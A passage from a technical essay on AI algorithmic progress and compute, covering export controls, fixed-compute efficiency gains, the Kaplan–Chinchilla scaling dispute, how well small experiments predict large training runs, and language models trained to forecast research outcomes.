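| Multi-query attention | 1 in training | 0.9 at most |
| The first three together | not given | 3.0–3.1 |

The figure for FlashAttention is misleading because Foley and colleagues estimated compute from GPU utilization. FlashAttention kept the GPU busier and cut training time by nearly a quarter, but their method counted the higher utilization as extra compute. Without the adjustment for utilization, the combined gain is about 3.5, as Josephson reports. For a small developer, this is a substantial gain that doesn't require more chips.

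Their estimates for compute-dependent advances, taken from earlier papers, were larger, at 10 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models. Josephson concludes that the largest advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate. The experiments hardly test this, because multi-query attention was the only compute-dependent method with a reliable result, and the researchers judged it by training loss, which it isn't meant to improve. They also used a single model size, so they couldn't see whether any gain changed with scale.

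### Finding ideas and checking them

The conclusion also conflicts with the history of the largest advances. The transformer, expert layers and multi-query attention all began in small experiments. Barnett estimates that all the training runs in the original transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 FLOP. At the speed DeepSeek got from its chips, one H800 could do that much computation in about 32 hours. Large runs increased the transformer's advantage, but researchers could notice it without them.

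However, research takes more compute than the published experiments used. Barnett's totals leave out failed attempts and most of the later work to check that an idea still helps in larger models. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. A developer that can't do large training runs can find ideas that look good at small scale, but can't easily tell which ones will still help at large scale.

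Tom Davidson, who helped define the compute-equivalent gain, argues that developers can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He points out that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though fewer runs now take place at the frontier. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading companies may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than an independent researcher can afford.

Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, while Josephson expects them to slow it without stopping it. Barnett's data support both views to some extent. Half of the catalogued innovations would have been possible with no more compute than was used to train GPT-2, or on hardware no faster than eight H100s. A quarter needed almost no training compute, because they only made existing calculations more efficient. But among the rest, the compute used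 rose 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, a typical innovation in this group will take about 10^24 FLOP by 2028. Barnett's evidence is stronger for past ideas, but the growth in compute use suggests that controls may matter more in future.

### When compute growth may slow

Compute scarcity may eventually affect every developer, because frontier training compute has grown much faster than chip performance per dollar. If higher spending covers the whole gap, it has to rise about 3.4-fold a year at recent rates. A training run that costs $1 billion today would then give way to one costing about $38 billion in three years and $430 billion in five. Compute is therefore unlikely to keep growing at this rate into the 2030s unless chips improve much faster or AI earns enough to pay for it.

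Memory may limit models before arithmetic does. Zhao and colleagues report that language models' memory demands grow by more than 1,000% a year, while the capacity of fast memory typically grows by less than 50%. Epoch AI notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. That could mean compute growth is already slowing, or that developers found better uses for their compute, such as preparing better data.

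### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

Forethought uses an early version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues to assess how much algorithms would have improved if compute had stopped growing. In that version, the estimated gain in algorithmic efficiency by 2025 is 21,400-fold if compute grows as it did historically, to 2 × 10^23 FLOP, but only 155-fold if compute stays fixed at 10^18 FLOP. Both estimates cover the same algorithms, but the scale-dependent ones bring much smaller gains at the lower scale.

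| | Compute grows as it did historically | Compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Total gain | 21,400 | 155 |
| Doublings of efficiency | 14.4 | 7.3 |
| Doubling time, counted from 2017 | 7 months | 13 months |
| Doubling time, counted from 2012 | 11 months | 21 months |

Forethought counts from 2017, when the transformer appeared, but the comparison starts from an LSTM of a type already available in 2012, so the last row may be fairer. Epoch AI derives a gain of 2.23-fold a year from the same study, or a doubling about every ten months, which is close to the last row. With either start year, about half of the doublings disappear when compute is fixed.

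Most of the 155-fold gain also comes from one change, replacing LSTMs with transformers. If the 2.6-fold gain from later refinements and expert layers also holds at 10^18 FLOP, a researcher who already had a transformer in 2017 and never got more compute would have seen architecture changes double efficiency only about every six years. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better data would have added about a 3-fold gain and better tokenizers about 1.6-fold.

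The total of 21,400 is less certain than the other figure because it is extrapolated much further beyond the experiments. It is also probably too high, since the latest version of the study roughly halves the corresponding estimate for 2023.

Data may also explain more of the historical progress than the study allows. Epoch AI's best guess is that all software improvements together, including better data and training after pretraining, cut the compute needed for a given ability tenfold each year (80% interval 2 to 50). It describes arguments that most of this comes from better data, some of it written by larger models. DistilBERT, for example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with about 3% of the training compute, but it learned from BERT, which had to be trained first. This kind of saving makes existing abilities available with less compute, but may do much less to create new ones once compute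 stops growing.

### Forecasts for frozen compute

The fixed-compute figure is a reason to lower forecasts of progress without new chips. If about half of past efficiency gains came from applying known methods at larger scales, those gains would stop when compute stopped growing. This affects the debate about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that do AI research improve themselves faster and faster on existing hardware. Some forecasters measure the returns to research as the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Returns above 1 imply accelerating progress. If efficiency quadruples, it has doubled twice, so the returns are 2. But if half of that gain, one doubling, came from larger training runs, research alone only doubled efficiency once and the returns are exactly 1.

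Forethought argues that the same evidence could also raise forecasts. If new kinds of improvement become available at each level of compute, the record at 10^18 FLOP is a poor guide to what researchers could find at 10^27. Compute frozen at today's frontier would still allow experiments that nobody could run in 2017. The past record may also make forecasts too low because researchers had little incentive to look for the best possible model at 10^18 FLOP while compute was growing quickly. Barnett expects that under a strict limit they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for different kinds of ideas.

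Measurements support lower forecasts, while the argument for higher ones is mostly that we don't know what happens at larger scales. This supports a somewhat lower central estimate but a wider range. Epoch AI's review similarly concludes that a software intelligence explosion is less likely than it seemed before but still possible.

### Caps on training runs

Forethought applies the calculation to a proposed treaty that would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP, less than the roughly 3.3 × 10^24 used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a run at the limit would match Grok 4, whose training is estimated at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, in less than six years. The proposal therefore also recommends restricting research on algorithms. If holding compute fixed halves the number of efficiency doublings per year, the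 same catch-up takes more than eleven years, and there is less need to restrict research.

These dates are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much progress slows at 10^24 FLOP. A cap would also leave existing larger models in place, and smaller models could learn from them unless the treaty prevented it.

A policy that lets compute grow while slowing algorithmic progress has the opposite problem, because scale-dependent methods become easier to notice as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer, even a badly built one might outperform an LSTM by a factor of 100 at today's scale, so somebody would probably discover it soon. AI 2040, another proposal that Forethought discusses, would slow algorithmic progress but let training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035.

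## How far small experiments predict large ones

A developer can usually do only one training run at its largest scale, so it has to choose the design based on smaller runs. The hopeful view is that careful small experiments can show in advance which methods will overtake others as compute grows. The dispute over how to divide compute between parameters and data is a good test of this view, because two leading laboratories studied the same question with the same kind of model and gave different advice.

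### Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's

A larger model has to train on less text if the compute budget stays the same, by the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of text as C^0.27, where C is the compute budget. A developer with ten times as much compute should therefore make the model more than five times larger but train it on less than twice as much text.

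The advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher 280 billion and Megatron-Turing NLG 530 billion, yet all three trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, then trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They concluded that model size and training text should grow at the same rate, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute (C^0.5). With a thousand times the compute, their rule gives 32 times the parameters and 32 times the text, while Kaplan's gives 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the text.

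To test their rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and over four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla did better than Gopher, GPT-3 and Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks, and its score of 67.5% on MMLU was more than 7 points above Gopher's. Because it was smaller, it also needed less compute to run.

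Comparing Kaplan's rule with Chinchilla's in small experiments would hardly have exposed the mistake. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules are similarly efficient within the range that Kaplan tested and diverge above it. Even above that range, Chinchilla's rule gives less than a tenfold gain in efficiency over much of the range that developers now use.

### The source of the disagreement

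Hoffmann and colleagues gave a reasonable but mostly wrong explanation for why their result differed from Kaplan's. They blamed the learning rate, which developers usually lower during training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for every run, so a model that trained on little text never reached the low rates at the end. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs.

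| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's method | 0.86 |
| Counting the computation in the last layer | 0.70 |
| And a shorter warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| And a learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 |
| Optimiser settings tuned for each model size, with no decay | 0.52 |

On a second dataset the last figure was 0.50. (Kaplan's own first fit gave 0.88, which the team lowered to 0.73 with a correction for batch size.)

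The errors affected the smallest models most. Leaving out the last layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary, understated compute by about 10% in the larger models and about 90% in the smallest. Kaplan's warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, lasted for 1.57 billion tokens. That was longer than the best total training length for some small models, so completing it meant training them on too much text. The amount of text needed therefore seemed high at small compute budgets and seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased.

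Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, put most of the blame on how Kaplan counted parameters. The count left out the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token in the vocabulary. For a model with N other parameters, they estimate the total as

N + 47,491 · N^(1/3).

Embeddings double the total parameter count of a model with 10 million other parameters, but add only 0.3% to one with 70 billion. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla law to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan had used, and left the embeddings out of the count. The exponent for how optimal model size grows with compute was 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

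The two explanations differ on how much each factor contributed, but both teams found that learning-rate decay mattered little and ended up close to Hoffmann's rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirms the rule.

Kaplan's team could probably have found the right scaling rule in 2020. Porian and colleagues recovered it from models with at most 901 million parameters and measurements up to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/22,000 of the compute used for Chinchilla. But Porian's team knew which answer they were trying to explain, and a team that didn't might have stopped correcting at an exponent of 0.70 or 0.60.

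### Tuning very small models

In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie and colleagues asked whether thorough tuning makes even tiny models informative. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with 268 million. At each size they tried many combinations of hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training, and kept the best.

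| Settings tried per size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | not visible |
| 16 | too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | clearly visible but imprecise |
| 256 | accurate |

Small models need this much searching because few settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tries four random settings therefore has a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one. Reaching 73% with the smaller model takes 16 tries. If the search is too short, the losses of small models depend largely on luck, and a curve fitted to them means little.

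Other choices made the law more precise but weren't needed for it to appear. Lowering the learning rate during training cut the squared error of the predictions by 98%. The method of counting parameters hardly mattered. This doesn't directly contradict Pearce and Song, because Lourie and colleagues judged how well a curve predicted loss, not how it divided compute between parameters and text.

A model with 4 million parameters trains in under an hour on one GPU, which makes a long search over its hyperparameters practical. Training 65,536 such models takes as much compute as training one with a billion parameters. Most researchers have never searched so widely, so some claims that small models are uninformative probably reflect poor tuning.

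The method predicts loss, not scores on particular tasks. In the earlier study, scores followed a regular trend on only 39% of tasks. Lourie and colleagues argue that predicting loss is enough for comparing model designs, because models trained on the same data have about the same abilities when their losses are equal. The argument fails when the data change, so they don't recommend the method for choosing training data.

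### Pre-norm and post-norm

They tested the method on the old question of where to put layer normalisation in a transformer. The original transformer normalised after adding a block's output to its input (post-norm). A 2018 design normalised before the block instead (pre-norm), which made training more stable. A 2019 study found pre-norm better in most settings but post-norm better for translation with plentiful data, and a theoretical analysis settled the matter only in 2020.

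Lourie and colleagues compared the two designs at 4, 34 and 134 million parameters, with 128 to 512 hyperparameter settings for each design at each size. The experiment took about as much compute as training five models with a billion parameters each. Pre-norm had the better scaling curve over the range they tested, and good settings for it were easier to find.

Beyond that range, the forecast depended on an assumption. A scaling law for loss has the form

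L = E + A · C^−α,

where E is the irreducible loss. When they let each design have its own E, the fitted curves crossed and post-norm eventually won. When they gave both the same E, pre-norm stayed ahead. They chose pre-norm because it did better near the data and was easier to tune. That agrees with current practice, but they knew the accepted answer beforehand. A team facing a new question would have had two contradictory forecasts and no such check.

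This is why they warn against choosing a winner by extrapolation. As compute grows, the second term shrinks and the comparison depends increasingly on E, which is hard to estimate from small models because their loss is still far above it. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the law several times, using a different sample of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the curves agreed near the data but gave very different values of E. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) reports that several sets of parameters can fit the same results equally well, and that the fitting software determines which set a researcher gets.

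### The uncertainty of a crossing point

Even without a floor to estimate, small errors in the exponents matter. In the earlier example, method B's loss is 20% higher than method A's today, and their exponents differ by 0.02, so the curves cross at 1.2^(1/0.02), or about 9,100 times today's compute. If a researcher knows the gap between the exponents only to within 0.005, the crossing could be anywhere from about 1,500 to 190,000 times today's compute.

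| Gap between exponents | B's excess loss at 1/100 of today's compute | Crossing point | Years away at 4.1× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 35% | 1,500 | 5.2 |
| 0.020 | 32% | 9,100 | 6.5 |
| 0.015 | 29% | 190,000 | 8.6 |

The crossing point could lie anywhere from about 1,500 to about 190,000 times today's compute, and to narrow that range the researcher would have to distinguish a 32% excess from one of 29% or 35%. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) notes more generally that an error in the exponent widens a forecast in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the test runs. Because compute grows exponentially, the forecast varies less in years, from five to nine. That is still useful to someone planning a research programme, but a developer can't use it to choose a method for its next model.

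Testing at a wider range of scales helps. At 1/10,000 of today's compute, the three excesses would be 51%, 44% and 38%, which are easier to tell apart. But those models would also be the hardest to tune, and a tuning error can produce a trend by itself. Suppose B's loss is 20% higher than A's at every scale, so the curves never cross. If poor settings raise B's loss by 10% in the run at 1/100 of today's compute, B's loss appears 32% higher there and 20% higher at today's compute, the same figures that a crossing at 9,100 times today's compute would give.

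### Carrying settings to larger models

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) describes μTransfer, a method for calculating a large model's settings from those that worked well for a small one. In a wider layer, each output adds up more inputs, so the same small change to every weight can alter the output more. μTransfer rescales the starting weights and learning rates to cancel this effect. For most of the weight matrices, a layer 16 times wider gets a learning rate 16 times smaller. The base learning rate that works best for a narrow model should then also work for a wide one.

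"Tensor Programs V" (Yang et al., 2022) tuned a model with 40 million parameters and used its settings to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. The tuning took 7% as much compute as the pretraining. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, the larger model scored 72.0% without being shown examples. A rerun with GPT-3's original settings scored 66.7%, and the original GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters scored 70.9%. Better settings therefore improved the score on this test about as much as doubling the model's size. If a new architecture had been trained with good settings and compared with the badly tuned model, researchers could easily have attributed the gain to the architecture.

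Later work found gaps in μTransfer. AdamW's weight decay normally multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the decay. If μTransfer makes η 16 times smaller, the decay becomes 16 times weaker. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) reports that learning rates then carry over poorly in longer runs, and that multiplying by 1 − λ instead fixes the problem. The same kind of mistake may explain part of Muon's shrinking advantage over AdamW. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) extends the method to deeper models and larger batches, but finds that the best settings for a short run still need adjusting for a longer one.

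Larger models are also less sensitive to imperfect settings, according to Lourie and colleagues, so small errors in the transferred values do less harm. Tuning is therefore one of the more predictable parts of scaling up, provided that the developer adjusts for everything that changes, not only width.

### Choosing training data with small models

Developers also use small models to choose training data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, with 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three random seeds for each. For every pair of datasets, it checked whether the one that did better at a small size also did better at the largest size. Results from models with 150 million parameters predicted the better dataset about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Those models used about 2% of the compute of the largest ones.

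Eight methods of fitting a curve to results from several model sizes did no better for the same compute than ranking the datasets at one size. This suggests that either few of these datasets changed rank predictably between 150 million and a billion parameters, or the fits were too noisy to detect those that did.

The choice of test mattered more. Results on ARC Easy, a set of simple science questions, were predictable with 100,000 times less compute than the target run, while those on BoolQ were hardly predictable. Small models were also more informative when Magnusson and colleagues measured the probability of the right answer instead of counting right answers. With suitable measures of this kind, 0.01% of the target compute was enough to make predictions over 80% accurate on five benchmarks, including MMLU and two programming tests.

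Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for every dataset at a given size, but different data can need different settings, and a developer will tune the final run to its chosen data. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared a web dataset with a version with more duplicates removed. At one common learning rate, a model with 125 million parameters performed better when trained on the original, but at a slightly higher rate it performed better when trained on the version with fewer duplicates.

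They explain the reversal with a single training step. With learning rate η, the step changes the loss on held-out text by roughly −aη + bη², where a measures how well the training data point the model towards better predictions of that text, and b measures the harm from overshooting. Suppose a = 3 and b = 10 for one dataset, and a = 2.5 and b = 4 for another. At η = 0.01, the first lowers the loss by 0.029 and the second by 0.025. At η = 0.1, the first lowers it by 0.20 and the second by 0.21, so changing only the learning rate reverses the ranking.

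Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the small models at a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The models learn less, but b hardly affects the ranking of datasets. They tested this on 23 datasets, tuning the larger models, of up to a billion parameters, separately for each one. The rank correlation between the small and large models' results (1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones) was below 0.75 at standard learning rates and above 0.92 at the low ones. They also proved that the approach works for a simplified type of network if it is wide enough.

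The remedy takes little compute and has good evidence behind it, but that evidence covers only training that passes through the data once. Strict data filters did harm when models trained repeatedly on the same text, and a single pass at a low learning rate cannot reproduce that effect. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) shows how quickly such rankings can change with model size. On text derived from Wikipedia, a model with 35 million parameters had a lower loss after 36 repetitions than after 24, but with 80 million parameters the loss was 0.139 lower after 24.

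Models can also be too small to predict how larger ones will rank data. *Olmix* (2026) reports that models with over 15 million parameters ranked mixtures of data much as a model with a billion did, but that the correlation fell to 0.73 for models with 1 million. Rankings can differ somewhat even between larger models. When *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared seven selections of fine-tuning data on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, every selection moved by one or two places in the ranking. The top two swapped places, but they differed by only 0.02 points at the larger size, so choosing the wrong one would have made almost no difference.

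### Real reversals, tuning errors and thresholds

A researcher can check whether a gain comes from a tuning error, as Sophia's apparent gain over AdamW did, by retuning both methods at the same size. This doesn't require a large run, but it may require hundreds of small ones.

If a difference remains, repeating the comparison at two or three well-separated sizes can show whether it is growing or shrinking, as it did for the LSTM and the transformer. The direction of the trend is much more reliable than an estimate of when one method will overtake the other. But the trend can change with the test conditions, as it did for expert layers once the amount of training text was no longer fixed.

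A method that works only above a certain model size may show no trend in small experiments. One of the researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) suggested that reinforcement learning from human preferences might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, tuning the method on GPT-1 would not reveal its value. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, point out that researchers can't study a behaviour with models too small to show it.

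Finer measurements can reveal a threshold at a smaller scale. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a test that measures very small chances of solving a task, and reports that it makes success rates predictable from small models. If a model's success rate rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, an ordinary test of 100 questions will probably show zero both times, but a test with enough attempts will show the tenfold improvement. This works only if the small models sometimes succeed, so it cannot measure the benefit of a method that needs an ability they lack.

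König and colleagues add that small experiments alone can't establish that their results hold at a larger scale, so someone has to run a larger experiment to check. Larger experiments have often confirmed the predictions from small ones when only the scale changed. DeepSeek, for example, accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the compute. Predictions have failed more often when the training data or other parts of the method changed too, and a new idea usually changes at least one of these.

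## Making research judgement depend on compute

A small experiment can guide a later decision only if the people or systems that learn from it know the conditions under which it was run. Researchers often remember only whether the method worked. A doctoral student hears that a method "doesn't work", and an AI system may train on the same conclusion as a label. Both may then apply that conclusion at scales where nobody has tested the method.

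### What a verdict leaves out

Let g(a, C, D, M) be the gain from idea a over a reference method, where C is compute, D is the training data, and M is the surrounding methods, such as the optimiser and the rest of the architecture. Each experiment measures g under one set of conditions. Recording the result as just "worked" or "failed" keeps only the sign of g and drops C, D and M.

A learner with many such records can work out how often an idea succeeded under the conditions people happened to test. That frequency is a good guide only if future conditions resemble past ones. Suppose a laboratory has run the same number of experiments every year for ten years, always at the largest scale its compute allowed, while its compute grew 4.1-fold a year. Nine tenths of its records come from runs that used less than a quarter of its current compute.

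Leaving out M can be just as misleading. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, recorded how changes to several small language models affected their loss. A simple statistical method that looks up the most similar changes in the records predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would improve a model called Nanochat by 0.018 bits per byte, because similar changes had mostly helped the other models. Instead, Nanochat got worse by 0.036, about six times the usual variation between repeated runs. Its standard recipe already used Muon, so it presumably had most of the available gain. Claude Opus 5, which had read a description of Nanochat but none of the records, predicted that it would get worse by 0.035.

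The two-curve example shows what happens when a record leaves out C. Method B's loss is 20% higher than A's at x = 1, 14.6% higher at x = 10, 9.4% higher at x = 100 and 4.5% higher at x = 1,000. A learner that stores only the verdict from each test has recorded four failures for B, and has become more confident each time that B is worse. But at x = 10,000, B's loss is 0.2% lower than A's.

### Discounting old results

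One remedy is to give old results less weight. Mathematicians have studied this idea in a version of the bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown average payouts. The gambler must divide plays between trying out machines and using the best one found so far. A standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each machine's average payout so far, with a larger bonus for machines it has played less, and plays the machine with the highest total.

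Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed two versions for payouts that change abruptly at unknown times. Discounted UCB multiplies the weight of every past payout by a factor γ, slightly below 1, at each step. At step t it plays the machine i with the highest value of

(1/N_i) · Σ γ^(t−s) · X_s + 2R · √(ξ · log n / N_i).

The sum runs over the steps s at which the algorithm played machine i, and X_s is the payout at step s. N_i is the sum of the weights γ^(t−s), n is the sum of N_i over all machines, R is the largest possible payout, and ξ is a constant. Sliding-window UCB is simpler and uses only the last τ steps.

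The bonus grows for machines the algorithm has not played recently. If γ is 0.9 and the algorithm does not play a machine for seven steps, N_i falls by about half and the bonus rises by about 45%. Eventually the algorithm plays that machine again, much as a laboratory might re-test a failed idea.

But discounting can't predict that B will overtake A, because an average of four disadvantages is still a disadvantage, whatever the weights. If the weight of each result halves with every tenfold increase in compute, B's average disadvantage at x = 1,000 is 8.2%, compared with 12.1% under equal weights. The learner can discover that B has overtaken A only by testing B again afterwards. Even then the average takes time to catch up, and Garivier and Moulines note that their algorithm may keep choosing the wrong machine for a while after a change.

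Discounting also wastes evidence that is still good. Four refinements to the transformer gave nearly the same gain at every scale tested, but a laboratory that discounts old results would have to keep measuring that gain. Theory gives a rough idea of how much more is lost when conditions change. If payouts never change, the total lost by not always playing the best machine can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of plays. Garivier and Moulines prove that if payouts can change abruptly, no algorithm can guarantee a loss that grows more slowly than the square root of the number of plays. For 10,000 plays, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100.

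A laboratory can reduce this waste by choosing experiments whose results will stay useful. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) showed that a popular bandit algorithm does badly in changing conditions because it ignores how quickly information goes out of date. The paper's alternative gives lower priority to information that will soon be out of date, and it did better in every changing environment simulated. By the same reasoning, a laboratory should spend less on a very precise comparison of A and B at today's scale than on estimating how fast the gap between them is closing.

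### Conditioning on scale and learning trends

A learner can instead record how much compute each result used and consult only results from a similar scale. For a decision at x = 1,000, it would use the 4.5% and ignore the 20%. It can keep the old results and use them again if somebody wants to train a small model.

Judging ideas separately for each set of conditions leaves less evidence for each judgement, and none at scales that nobody has tried. With five levels of compute, three kinds of data and four surrounding recipes, there are 60 combinations, so 1,000 results leave about 17 for each.

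A learner of trends combines results from different scales. The ratio of B's loss to A's falls by about 4.5% with each tenfold increase in compute, so it should fall from 1.045 at x = 1,000 to about 0.998 at x = 10,000.

| What the learner uses | Forecast for B at x = 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | another failure |
| Average of all four results | 12.1% worse than A |
| Average with discounting | 8.2% worse |
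| Result from the nearest scale | 4.5% worse |
| Trend | 0.2% better |

The trend gives the right answer here because the example has no noise and both methods follow exact power laws. Real forecasts are much less certain, and the learner needs well-tuned runs at several scales. It also has to assume that the data and surrounding methods stay the same, or know how changes in them would affect the trend.

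None of the three remedies works for methods with a threshold. If a method gives no benefit until x = 10,000, every result before that is zero. The discounted average is zero, the trend is flat, and there is no result from the scale that matters. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) deals with options that improve over time, but it assumes that payoffs never fall and that each rise is no larger than the one before. B fits this pattern, since it gains 5.4, 5.2 and then 4.9 percentage points on A. The assumptions exclude methods with a threshold, because they imply that an option that has stopped improving can never start again.

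We can therefore infer little from flat results about what happens at larger scales. In *Stanford CS25*, a lecture by Wei and Chung of OpenAI, Jason Wei described sorting 202 tasks by how scores changed with model size. On 33% of them, small models failed and larger ones suddenly improved. On 22%, scores stayed flat. A listener asked whether the loss had given any warning of the sudden improvements. Wei had not noticed any, though the data lacked many intermediate model sizes. Unless a finer measure reveals hidden progress, researchers have to repeat the experiment at a larger scale to find out whether a flat score will rise.

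### Systems that predict research results

Several groups have trained or tested language models on research judgement. Their labels differ, and so does what a model can learn from them.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used experimental results to train a model to predict which of two research ideas would work better. Each pair of ideas came from the same conference paper, and the winner was the one that did better on more benchmarks. After fine-tuning on 6,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 with a paper-search tool picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 test pairs. Without the fine-tuning, it did little better than guessing. On 45 pairs about language processing, the fine-tuned model was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for a majority vote of five experts. It was also right on 63.6% of 33 unpublished pairs, though random guessing would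 do at least that well about 8% of the time.

The model saw descriptions of the two ideas and the benchmarks, with no separate entry for compute. Taking both ideas from one paper makes the comparison fairer, but the label then usually reflects one experimental set-up. The model can learn which idea won in that set-up, but not whether the other would win at a hundred times the scale. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes its labels from public leaderboards and reports that small fine-tuned models matched or beat frontier models.

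Citations are easier to collect than experimental results, but they measure something different. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, labelled by which paper had more citations. The best model saw only titles, abstracts and dates, and picked the more-cited paper in 83.1% of 904 pairs from 2025, the year after its latest training papers.

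Researchers mostly cite work they can use at the time. If two papers had introduced A and B at x = 1, the one about A would probably have collected more citations for years, and the model would have learned from the citation labels to prefer it. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential late. They also used one of their judges to train a second model to propose ideas. Three other language models chose its ideas over the untrained version's about 80% of the time, but nobody ran the experiments. Training of this kind could steer a system away from ideas that need more compute than most researchers have.

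Preferences are a third kind of label. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a language model, then used the scores to build 92 pairs in which one proposal was clearly preferable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, other models were close to chance, and the estimate for human experts was 77%. The labels were hard to get. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed with their colleagues' preferences only 53% of the time. When models were shown examples of past judgements, they often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. *TASTE* can show whether a model shares experts' current opinions, but not whether those opinions will hold up at larger scales.

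A benchmark with a similar name, TASTE-Bench, tests models on choices that come up during long research and engineering tasks. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) reports that the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, chose correctly 59.7% of the time.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scored models on the results of experiments they chose. In each of eight tasks, the model proposed experiments and a separate coding agent ran them, with a limit of 40 hours on one H100. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the score of the best human attempt, from a pool of 24 experts, with less than half the compute, a 2.3-fold gain (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Models were worse than the best experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

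All these experiments ran at one small scale. At the speed DeepSeek got from its chips, 40 hours is about 5 × 10^19 FLOP, one ten-millionth of the estimate for Grok 4. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this limit and that they gave models the problems instead of asking them to choose which were worth solving.

Only Wang and colleagues gave the predicting model a full description of the experimental conditions, including the budget and the reference recipe. Their 2,653 records took about 172,000 H100 hours to produce. Claude Opus 5 predicted how changes would rank on each of five small language models without seeing any records from that model. Giving it records from the other four raised the average rank correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. The lookup method that had failed on Nanochat reached only 0.36 with the same records, probably because it could not adjust for differences between recipes.

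| System | Labels | Is scale an input? | Are tests later than training? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | benchmark wins | not separately | yes | 77% |
| Tong and colleagues | citations | not separately | yes | 83.1% |
| Baig and colleagues | experts' preferences | not separately | no later outcomes | 60% |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | scores of chosen experiments | fixed | new tasks | 2.3 times the experts' efficiency |
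| Wang and colleagues | measured gains | yes, but it hardly varies | no | correlation of 0.73 |

The tests on later papers cover too short a period to show whether a model's judgement stays accurate after a large change in compute. When compute grows 4.1-fold in a year, B's disadvantage falls from 20% to 16.7%, so a forecaster who ignored compute would still be right about B. A harder test would ask a model trained only on text written by 2010 to judge ideas from the next ten years. The closest published result is from Wen and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5, whose knowledge ended in 2021. It reached only 53.7% on pairs that included ideas from after mid-2024. They suspect outdated knowledge was part of the reason, but GPT-3.5 is also a weaker model.

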